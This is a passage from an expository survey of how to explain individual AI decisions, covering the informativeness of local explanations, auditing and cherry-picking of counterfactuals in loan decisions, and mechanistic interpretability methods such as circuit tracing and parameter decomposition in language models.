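Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network, with five convolutional layers, on small photographs. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. Their own program took about 32 minutes per image in one configuration and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. Another configuration freed 241, so in both cases more than half the image, on average, remained in the reason.

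A language model with billions of weights is hundreds of times larger than any of these networks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which deals with the type of network behind most language models, aims to prove narrower statements rather than verify arbitrary language models from end to end. An example is that a small circuit extracted from a model makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a stated range. Testing a single counterfactual is simpler. To check whether a different word in a prompt would have changed a chatbot's answer, someone can change the word and run the model again with the same random settings.

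## What one explanation reveals about the model

A sufficient reason can reveal more about the model than a counterfactual, because it covers many applications at once, while a counterfactual may cover only one besides the applicant's own. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mathematical test of whether an explanation reveals anything substantial, and finds that most popular methods fail it unless the model is known to be fairly simple. This may be the most serious theoretical objection to the claim that an explanation needs only a few factors, because it suggests that nobody can learn much from a short local explanation without already knowing something about the whole model.

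### Ruling out possible models

Suppose Applicant A knows only that the bank's model turns three yes/no facts into an approval or a refusal. The model could give either output for each of the eight kinds of applicant, so it could be any of 2⁸ = 256 functions. Her refusal rules out half of them, leaving 128. An explanation can teach her more about the model only by ruling out some of those 128.

The bank now tells her that her unclean payment record and short employment are a minimal sufficient reason for the refusal. The model must therefore also refuse Applicant B, who shares those two facts but has an inadequate income, which leaves 64 functions. Because the reason is minimal, an unclean record is not sufficient by itself, so the model must approve at least one of the two kinds of applicant with an unclean record and long employment. That rules out a quarter of the 64 functions. Short employment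 is not sufficient by itself either, which rules out a quarter of the rest, so 64 × ¾ × ¾ = 36 functions remain.

This count is only an illustration, and it works because the loan model has so few possible inputs. If income can be any amount of money, infinitely many functions may remain both before and after an explanation. Günther and colleagues therefore measure something else. Let F be the set of functions that the recipient considers possible, f the actual model, x₀ the input and E(f, x₀) the explanation. They compare two sets:

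- F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}, the functions that agree with the output.
- F_explain = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}, the functions that agree with both the output and the explanation.

They call an explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one function. An explanation that a bank invents without looking at its model is trivial. An explanation that only repeats the output is also trivial, even though it is perfectly faithful.

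To be informative, an explanation must also make the remaining set less complex, so that R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict). R_n is the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure from learning theory:

R_n(G) = E[ sup over g in G of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

To calculate it, one draws n random inputs x₁, …, x_n and labels each one +1 or −1 by coin toss (the labels are the σᵢ). One then finds the closest match to the labels that any function in G achieves, and averages the result over many draws. If G can match almost any labels, knowing that the model belongs to G gives almost no information about how it treats those n applicants.

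For the loan model, with approval as +1, refusal as −1 and all eight kinds of applicant equally common, the two measures compare as follows:

| What the bank tells Applicant A | Functions left | Rademacher complexity for n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the model refused her | 128 | 7/8 |
| A clean record would have got her approved | 64 | 6/8 |
| Her unclean record and short employment are a minimal sufficient reason | 36 | 6/8 |
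| Either a clean record or long employment would have got her approved | 32 | 5/8 |
| Her exact SHAP scores | 1 | 0 |

The first complexity is 7/8 because one random applicant in eight has the same facts as Applicant A, and every remaining function refuses that applicant whatever the coin shows. For the other seven kinds of applicant, some remaining function matches whichever label the coin gives. The SHAP scores identify the model completely, since no other function that refuses Applicant A gives her income a score of +5/24. She would need a computer or a long calculation by hand to work this out, but Günther and colleagues' test doesn't measure whether a person could extract the information.

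### Why a slope can reveal nothing

If an applicant knows that the model is linear, she can work out the whole model from its output and gradient at her own input. But Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1.

The proof starts with a function that matches the random labels as well as possible. One can give this function any slope at x₀ by bending it only in a region around x₀ so small that it contains none of the sampled applicants, which leaves the match to the labels unchanged. Requiring a particular gradient at x₀ therefore rules out many functions, but the remaining set can still fit random labels just as well.

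A similar trick works even when a model is almost linear. Suppose the model gives an applicant who earns £30,000 a score of 0.4, and the score rises by 0.01 for every extra £1,000. If we subtract 0.001 × sin(20(x − 30)), where x is income in thousands of pounds, her score stays at 0.4 and no other score moves by more than 0.001, but the slope at £30,000 becomes −0.01. Judging by the gradient, earning more would lower her score, although at £32,000 it would be about 0.42.

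Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't solve this, because the slope in the example never exceeds 0.03. One also has to limit how quickly the slope changes:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖.

Gradients are informative for functions that satisfy both limits, because the output at x can then differ from a straight-line prediction by at most ½β‖x − x₀‖². If β were 0.001 in the income example, a slope of −0.01 at £30,000 would guarantee a score between 0.378 and 0.382 at £32,000.

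When β is zero the function is linear, and as β grows the class approaches that of all differentiable functions. Günther and colleagues don't know how large β can be before gradients stop being useful in practice. They note that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a model can have many weights and still be simple in the required sense.

Whether a model counts as simple also depends on the explanation method. A decision tree only three questions deep is simple by most standards, but its output is constant between cut-offs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out only trees with a cut-off exactly at the applicant's values, so the explanation is non-trivial but not informative.

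### Counterfactuals, SHAP scores and anchors

The results for other methods follow a similar pattern. All the functions below have limited outputs, and some of the positive results hold only when n is large enough.

| Explanation | Not informative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with limited slope and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
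| A counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the bank also gives the counterfactual's score |
| The nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |
| SHAP scores | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
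| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |

An ordinary counterfactual reveals the model's output for one more application. In the loan model, that application accounted for an eighth of all applicants. With continuous features, a random applicant has almost no chance of matching it exactly, so a flexible function can agree with the counterfactual and still fit any labels for everyone else. A tree at most K questions deep has no more than 2^K endpoints, and agreeing with the counterfactual uses one of them.

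If the model's slope is limited (Lipschitz continuity), one score also puts bounds on the scores for nearby inputs. Suppose the score can't change by more than 0.02 per £1,000, the cut-off is 0.5, and the applicant would score 0.52 with an income of £32,000. The model would then approve her at any income from £31,000 to £33,000, if nothing else changed.

The nearest counterfactual reveals more because it guarantees that no smaller change would reverse the refusal. The model would therefore also refuse every applicant who differs from this one by less than that change. In practice, programs usually search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so they don't provide this guarantee.

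The SHAP result is more surprising, since SHAP uses the model's outputs across the whole population. But the scores depend only on the average output and on outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. With continuous features, random applicants almost never share one. A deep enough tree can put each of them in a tiny region, give them any labels, and set its other outputs so that the applicant's SHAP scores match the given scores. This is possible even when the features don't interact, the case where SHAP scores are easiest to interpret. The problem doesn't arise for the loan model because its inputs fall into eight known groups. Günther and colleagues prove a similar positive result for functions that are constant within each cell of a known grid.

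Much like Applicant A's sufficient reason, an anchor without exceptions guarantees the same decision throughout a region, and it is informative however complicated the model is. If the anchor allows exceptions, in a deep tree they can fall exactly where the sampled applicants are.

### Uninformative does not mean useless

The result for anchors also exposes a weakness in the test. Suppose a bank truthfully says that its model refuses 99% of applicants with short employment. A random applicant with short employment then has a 99% chance of refusal, whatever the model is, and that is worth knowing. Günther and colleagues' test can still classify the statement as uninformative, because for any sample of these applicants, some deep tree would approve everyone in the sample and refuse 99% of the other applicants with short employment.

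SHAP scores can also reveal something without passing the test. They add up to the difference between the output and the average output, so anyone who has the scores and the output can calculate the average. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that, without a guarantee of simplicity or stability, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local explanations. Their theorems show only that, if the model could be arbitrarily complicated, these explanations place no limit on how it treats a given handful of other applicants.

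A recipient also rarely has to consider every possible function. If she knows that the model predicts well on new data, she can reasonably doubt that it contains thousands of strange exceptions. But that knowledge comes from testing the model on many people, not from the explanation of her own case.

Günther and colleagues assume that the provider calculates each explanation exactly, so their results hold even when the provider acts in good faith. A developer trying to debug her own model faces the same limits as a suspicious applicant.

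### A reason for one decision only

Applicant A could object that she wanted to know why the model refused her, not to learn about the function. An explanation can give her that reason without describing how the model treats anyone else.

Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to judge an explanation method formally by considering each explanation in isolation. They add that all practical methods examine the model's outputs for other inputs, so an explanation necessarily restricts which functions could have produced it. Both points are reasonable, but they don't fully address Applicant A's case. "A clean record would have got you approved" depends on one other input. If she asked only about that input, the sentence fully answers her question, even if it would fail the test for a more complicated model.

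Her objection therefore works when the explanation covers exactly the inputs she cares about. If the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake, it can rerun the application with a clean record and tell her whether the mistake changed the decision, without assuming that the model is simple. The objection works less well for gradients, because a gradient describes infinitely small changes and no applicant can raise her income by an infinitely small amount. To use the gradient, she has to assume that the slope stays about the same over some range.

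It also fails when the recipient extends an explanation to a new situation, often without noticing. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her current account. The bank refuses her a loan and says she should increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year, and reapply at 34. Her new application would differ from the old one in age, income and balance, while the bank's counterfactual explanation changed only the balance.

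She has assumed that a higher income can't hurt her and that being two years older won't matter. Both assumptions may be correct, but the counterfactual doesn't establish either. The same paper shows a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) in which moving further in the recommended direction turns an approval back into a refusal. A bank using such a model could give her a true explanation and still refuse her after two years of saving. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2026) makes the related point that people who receive partial explanations can misinterpret a model and unintentionally act against their own interests.

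### Adding a guarantee

One solution is to state how far an explanation extends. In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as a triple (E(f, x₀), r, δ), made up of the explanation, a radius r, and a guarantee that the explanations of any two inputs x and y within that radius differ by at most δ‖x − y‖. This guarantee makes a gradient informative about any differentiable function of limited slope, which a gradient alone is not. The guarantee covers only one neighbourhood, so the rest of the model can be as irregular as its slope limit allows.

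The 2026 paper, by most of the same researchers, turns this idea into "explanation cards" for people without technical training. One card is for a loan applicant whom a decision tree rejected because she has no savings. It advises her to save 100 Deutschmarks (the tree was trained on old German credit data). It says this advice holds for any larger amount, provided that she doesn't open a checking account, and that her housing and other loans make no difference. It also warns that a change in her job or number of dependents could change the decision.

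Formally, the advice relies on a box of inputs around the counterfactual x_C. The counterfactual is stable if there are lower limits l and upper limits u such that l < x_C < u and f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u, where t is the cut-off for approval. The limits can be infinite, as the upper limit on savings is here.

The applicant can use the card without seeing the tree, but the bank can't write the card from two runs of the model. The bank has to establish the output for every application in the box. It can do this for a decision tree by reading the cut-offs, but for a neural network it would need a verifier, which has the same practical limits here as in proving sufficient reasons. The guarantee thus requires more work from the explainer so that the recipient doesn't need to know about the model.

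### Checking explanations afterwards

A bank could also print a false guarantee. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked whether customers or a regulator could discover this by collecting many decisions and their explanations. They represent a local explanation as a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region around the applicant and g_x is a simple rule meant to match the model there. Anchors fit this description directly. Gradients and LIME fit it approximately, but SHAP does not, because it has no clear region or rule.

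The explanation's local loss is the share of applicants in R_x for whom g_x gives the wrong output. The auditor wants to estimate how often this loss reaches some threshold γ. She receives a random sample of applications with the model's outputs and explanations, but can't submit applications of her own.

The difficulty is that she can check a rule only against other applicants who happen to fall in its region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of applications she needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also describe an auditing method that succeeds, ignoring constants and logarithms, with

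1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

applications, where ε₁ is the permitted error in the threshold and ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated frequency. If the smallest region contains a thousandth of the population, and γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, the second term is already 10 million.

Regions can be far smaller when there are many features. In one example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one output on the middle sphere and the other on the remaining two. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 30 features, that is about one person in 69 trillion. Anchors for small tables of data can cover much larger groups, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check those.

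They conclude that users who pool their decisions can never guarantee that explanations of complex, high-dimensional models are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. She might not need its weights, though. If she could choose which applications to submit and knew what realistic applicants in a region looked like, she could use about 740 queries to estimate the local loss of one explanation to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, however rare such applicants are. Even a low loss wouldn't prove that the explanation was fair, because an accurate rule can still mislead.

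A bank may be able to mislead an applicant without lying. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender called Bob who refuses a loan to Alice. He tells her that she would have succeeded if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have succeeded if she had identified as male. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, so by his own standard he should have given her the second one.

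A lender could also choose the standard for the best counterfactual after seeing the candidates. In another of their examples, an applicant is 30, earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. One counterfactual changes her gender and raises her income to €28,000. Another keeps her gender but raises her income to €26,000, gives her a permanent job and makes her a year older. The first is better if one counts changed features, because it changes two and the second changes three. The second is better on a common measure of distance, where it scores 1.025 and the first scores 1.044. A lender who wanted to hide the role of gender could therefore say that he uses distance.

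Hinns and colleagues found that auditors often can't detect this kind of selection, even with full access to the procedure that generates the explanations. Honest explanations already vary so much that the selected ones don't stand out on the usual measures of quality. Hinns and colleagues recommend setting the procedure in advance and making it reproducible, instead of relying on auditors to detect selection later. In Alice's case, though, an auditor who could run the model could find what Bob left out just by changing her gender in the input.

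## Which internal parts and weights one output uses

An auditor who changes Alice's gender and sees a refusal become an approval has learned that the model used her gender, but not how. The network might have added it directly to her score, or it might first have combined it with her employment history. Finding out requires examining the computation between the input and the output. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to do this, and its methods need the model's weights as well as its outputs.

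Most of this research is on language models, which are usually transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position using many neurons. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A reader can therefore learn very little from a list of the neurons active for one prompt.

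### Tracing one prediction

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by replacing the neurons with internal features that people can more easily name. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP layer while using only a few features at a time. If x is the state of the original network at some layer, then

a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x) and ŷ = Σ W_dec · a.

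Here a is how active each feature is, and JumpReLU sets small values to zero. The reconstructed output ŷ is a sum over the features at this layer and all earlier ones. Training adjusts W_enc and W_dec to reduce the sum of ‖ŷ − y‖², the squared difference from the true output y, and a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at each token.

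Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy. For a research model with 18 layers, it chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (These were harder than average, since Ameisen and colleagues left out any that the original answered with at least 80% confidence.)

To study one prompt, they correct the copy so that its output matches the original model's exactly. They hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed at their values in the original model on that prompt, and add error terms equal to whatever the features failed to reconstruct. Because the error terms force the outputs to match, the match is not evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

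Fixing the attention patterns also makes the direct effects of features on one another linear. If feature s has activation a_s, its contribution to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The total input to t is the sum of all such contributions. Suppose that a feature for Texas receives an input of 10, made up of 7 from features for Dallas, 1 from a feature for the word "state" and 2 from error terms. A researcher can trace the first 8 further back, but not the other 2.

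An attribution graph shows these contributions all the way from the prompt to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the ones with little influence on the output. How much it removes is a choice, as the results for one prompt show:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
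| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for. There is no natural cutoff for which internal features to include, so the number that "mattered" depends partly on how much of the computation the explainer is willing to leave out.

The graph describes the corrected copy, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or boosting features in the original and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

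### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Haiku would give the same answer whether it worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or had memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. Both paths led to features that favour the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside these two steps, so Haiku seems to have used both kinds of reasoning at once. They then changed the features inside Haiku:

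| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, the features for naming a capital barely change, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Haiku gives answers that are not capitals |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate features for California | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The third result is the most convincing. If Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California.

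The method can also show why a model preferred one answer to another. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a description of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Haiku's features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, influenced which further symptom it suggested asking about. When the researchers suppressed those features, its leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of a biliary disorder, the rival diagnosis. The model therefore represented the alternative itself, rather than the questioner alone having it in mind.

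These examples support the claim that explaining one output requires only a few factors, at least for the person who receives the explanation. Someone can follow the path from Dallas to Austin without knowing how Haiku adds numbers or writes poetry. The finding also holds beyond Haiku. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

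### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a public version of the method, also says the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

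Error terms are one reason. Haiku's largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, averaged over layers. An error in one place may have a large effect on the output or none, so this figure isn't the unexplained share of any particular answer. The replacement score is a more direct measure, because it is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 but the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence came from error terms. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports an average completeness of 0.83 and an average replacement score of 0.53 for simplified graphs of two prompts about capitals. Nearly half of the influence couldn't be traced through features alone, even though prompts of this kind are much studied.

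The missing part is sometimes needed to explain the output. Haiku refused when someone asked it to write malware in a request disguised by odd spelling and capital letters. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. The prompt was probably harder for the transcoder to reconstruct because it was unlike ordinary text. Unusual prompts are often the ones people most want explained.

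Holding the attention patterns fixed also means that the graph doesn't show why the model looked at a particular word. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Haiku predicts "Sally", and its graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model looked back at that word because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, when Haiku correctly chose option (B), 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B and not to anything about the war. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later developed a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of features and add the results to the graphs.

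The graphs also normally show only active features, although an output can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that favour saying it can't answer, and it suppresses them when it recognises a name such as Michael Jordan. To explain why it invented an answer about someone, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive. Including every inactive feature would add tens of millions to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up person, Michael Batkin, which meant they had to choose a comparison first.

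The parts that remain in a graph may still not match the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of suppressing the first feature in the original model. Predictions for the layer just after a change were reasonably accurate, but errors grew over later layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence for a single tested step than for a long untested chain of steps.

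### Splitting up the weights

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the MLP layers and doesn't show which of the original weights produced the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to identify those weights with adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which splits the weights into components and finds which ones each output needs. They tested it on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

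In the loan model with weights of 2, 1 and 1, for example, the weights are the sum of three components, (2, 0, 0) for income, (0, 1, 0) for payment record and (0, 0, 1) for employment. An applicant with adequate income, a clean record and short employment gets exactly the three points needed for approval. Her approval depends on the income and record components, because removing either would turn it into a refusal. Removing the employment component wouldn't change the result, since it adds nothing to her score.

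Applicant A, who has only adequate income, gets two points, and the bank refuses her. Removing components can only lower her total, so a list of the components her refusal needs would be empty. The bank refuses her because of what her application lacks, so the weights an output uses are not the same as the reasons for it.

A neural network's weights form large matrices, which VPD splits into much simpler ones:

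W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each component c responds to one pattern, v_c, in the activity that reaches it, and adds another pattern, u_c, to what it passes on. (Bushnaq and colleagues call these subcomponents, and sometimes group them into larger components.) There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so they train the components to meet four aims:

- Together, the components add up to the original weights. A leftover term makes up any difference.
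- Each input needs as few components as possible.
- Any set of components that includes the needed ones is enough to give the original output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The third aim resembles the definition of a sufficient reason, with components in place of input features. For each input, a separate neural network gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1. A component must stay fully on if g = 1 and can be set anywhere from off to fully on if g = 0.

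An alternative test, turning off all the unneeded components at once and checking that the output stays the same, is too easy to pass. If two components push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, so both look unneeded, even though removing either one alone would change the output. VPD has to count both as needed.

About 10,000 components are in use across the model, which gives more combinations than any computer could check. VPD therefore tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging one it can find, repeatedly adjusting how far each unneeded component is turned on to move the output further from the original. Training then changes the components and their importance values so that combinations found by this search change the output less. Shapley values for the components could not replace the search, because they average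 over combinations and can hide a rare one that breaks the explanation.

### How much of the model one token uses

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD up to 38,912 components, and it used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of those 10,000, or 2.1%, at each token position. This is some of the best evidence that one output can depend on a small part of a network, although three details weaken it.

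A component can involve every weight in its matrix, so 2.1% of the components isn't the same as 2.1% of the weights. Specifying one component takes either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so specifying 205 would take between 0.3 and 0.8 million. That is well below 67 million, but still far more than a person could read.

The count also leaves out the matrices that convert tokens into internal activity and back, which contain more than half of the model's weights.

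Finally, the needed components don't fully reproduce the model. Running it with only those components raised its average prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the original model's level after 12% of training. With all the components on, the loss was 2.72. So the components together describe the weights well, but some that VPD marks as unneeded for a given token still help a little.

### Six components or 150

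Given the words "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components behind this one prediction. They did it twice, once with the easy test that turns off everything else, and once with random and adversarial removal. The easy test left 6 components and the stricter one left 150:

| Components kept fully on | Probability of "her" with all others off | With the others partly on at random | With the others set to do the most damage |
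|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Less than 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six components are easy to interpret. Four of them carry the information that "princess" is female forward to the word "lost". The other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. The six also work for "The lady lost", where the model also predicts "her". Most people would probably accept this as the explanation, and removing one of the six from the whole model changes its top prediction to "his".

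But the six components alone give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which is a warning sign. Other components support other words, so turning them off makes "her" more likely. Turning the right ones back on reduces the probability of "her" to almost zero, so the short explanation leaves out whatever normally prevents them from having this effect. Even the 150 components are incomplete, since an attack can lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to understand the full set.

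The adversarial test can reveal components that matter in the ordinary model but that an easier test misses, even though the model never runs with its components in the arrangements the adversary chooses. In another example from Bushnaq and colleagues, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after an opening angle bracket and the text "u, v". They took 158 components that matter for this prediction and removed the ones that carry information out of the second attention layer. With everything outside the 158 also turned off, the probability stayed at about 1, so the removed components seemed irrelevant. Under the adversarial test, it fell to 0.021. Removing the same components from the otherwise intact model, with no adversary, lowered it to 0.015.

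The objection still has some force. Bushnaq and colleagues say that requiring perfect resistance to attack would be too strict, because an adversary could combine tiny effects from unused parts of the network until they changed the output. Nearly every part might then count as needed. The researchers have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough, and suggest choosing the level based on which changes people expect to make to the model. The number of components an output uses therefore depends on a tolerance, as it does for attribution graphs.

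Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the exercise with "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his". The stricter test left 160 components, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess example. The easy test again left six. When they ran the princess sentence with only the prince's six components, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model may default to a male pronoun unless something in the sentence indicates otherwise. If so, part of the reason for "his" is that no component detected a female noun, and a list of active components would not show this absence.

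Another way to test an account of the weights is to edit them. Bushnaq and colleagues found a component that responds to the first character of emoticons, and changed what it passes on so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. Retraining the model on 947 examples with a standard method worked better. They also acknowledge that they chose an unusually easy case. The result is modest evidence that they correctly identified what one component does.

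### Why a graph is not the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues also draw attribution graphs between their components, but they say that explaining such a graph isn't the same as explaining the network's computation. The graph shows how strongly one component influences another for a single input. It doesn't show the rule by which a component's inputs produce its output, and nobody could calculate the model's answer from the graph alone.

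In the loan model, a graph for the approved applicant would show two points from income and one from her payment record. It wouldn't show the cut-off of three, so a reader couldn't tell from it that one more missing fact would have led to a refusal. A full account of the computation would include the points, the sum and the cut-off, and would give the right output for all eight kinds of applicant.

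The strengths in the graph can also be misleading, because Bushnaq and colleagues calculate them from gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change. When an attention layer already puts almost all of its weight on one word, a small change in the information it receives hardly affects where that weight goes, but removing the information might redirect the weight completely. The graph would then understate the information's influence.

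How much this matters depends on the question. Finding out whether Haiku used the fact that Dallas is in Texas doesn't require a formula for every step, because an intervention can settle it. Predicting what the model will do when several features change at once does require those formulas, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to work out.

### Training models to be easier to read

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to avoid much of this difficulty by training weight-sparse transformers, models whose weights are forced to be mostly zero. Each part of the network therefore connects to few others. A zero weight can be ignored for every input, whereas VPD looks for components that a particular input doesn't need. Sparsity makes the circuits that produce an output easier to interpret, but it also makes the models less capable.

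VPD searches an existing model for simple parts that may not be there. A weight-sparse model is trained to have fewer connections to search, but it is a different model from the one people already use. A bank couldn't explain last year's refusals by training a sparse model this year, because the new model might refuse the same applicants for different reasons. It could use a sparse model for future decisions if it accepted the loss of capability.

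### What it takes to find the few parts

Producing a short account of one output can require a great deal of information. VPD uses all the weights in the matrices it splits, and its components are trained on a large body of text. The importance values for "The princess lost" come from a network trained on many other sentences. Transcoders also need training on a broad range of text before anyone can use them to trace a single prompt. Much of this work is done only once per model, since the same features or components serve for every prompt.

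Tracing one output doesn't require training over many inputs. Arora and colleagues trace ordinary neurons, which avoids training a transcoder, and calculate each neuron's influence on the output from one run of the model and its gradients. They cite earlier work showing that circuits of MLP neurons need about as few parts as circuits built from some kinds of trained features. The method requires no other prompts, but it still uses the whole network because every layer takes part in the calculation.

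Saying what the parts mean requires other prompts. A number for neuron 5,000 in layer 12 doesn't tell a reader what that neuron represents. Researchers call a feature "Texas" after looking at other texts that activate it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) labels features by changing the places named in the original prompt, making four or five variations, and checking which features respond. The test that produced "Sacramento" also needed a second prompt, about Oakland, to find the features for California.

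Feature labels based on examples can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, where they could check a feature's behaviour on all 10,000 possible pairs of numbers, and found that they had mislabelled several features. One that seemed to detect sums ending in 5 actually detected a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable in subjects such as refusals, where nobody can list every case.

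A language model can also do the naming. Arora and colleagues have one model describe a group of neurons and another predict the group's behaviour from the description. On the capitals task, predictions from the model's descriptions of what activates a group had an average correlation of 0.77 with its true behaviour, about the same as predictions from people's descriptions (0.78). For a group's effect on the output, the model's descriptions did better than people's, at 0.81 compared with 0.65.

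### Whether explanations of single outputs add up

If explanations of single outputs could be combined, researchers could build up an explanation of the whole model one prompt at a time.

Bushnaq and colleagues show why this can fail even when every explanation looks perfect. Suppose someone creates a separate component for each training example, chosen so that it alone gives the model's output for that example. Each output then needs exactly one component, and a final component makes them all add up to the original weights. The result is a lookup table, which reproduces the model's output for every training example but doesn't show how the model computes those outputs or what it will do on new inputs.

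The adversarial test rules this out, because an invented component would disturb the output on other examples when it was turned back on. More generally, let S₁ be the components needed for input x₁ and S₂ those needed for x₂. If the third aim holds, a model that keeps both sets should give nearly the right output for both inputs:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂).

The princess and prince examples share 95 components, so an account of both would have 150 + 160 − 95 = 215 components, counting a component separately at each position. If the model reuses its parts, each added sentence should bring in fewer new components. There is some evidence of this reuse. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity from half to four times the original, the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by one measure. By contrast, the number of transcoder features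 kept increasing with capacity.

That growth makes explanations based on transcoders harder to combine. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active for all of them. Each feature they found covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had narrower features. Explanations of the twelve outputs might then include twelve different features for what a reader would consider the same step.

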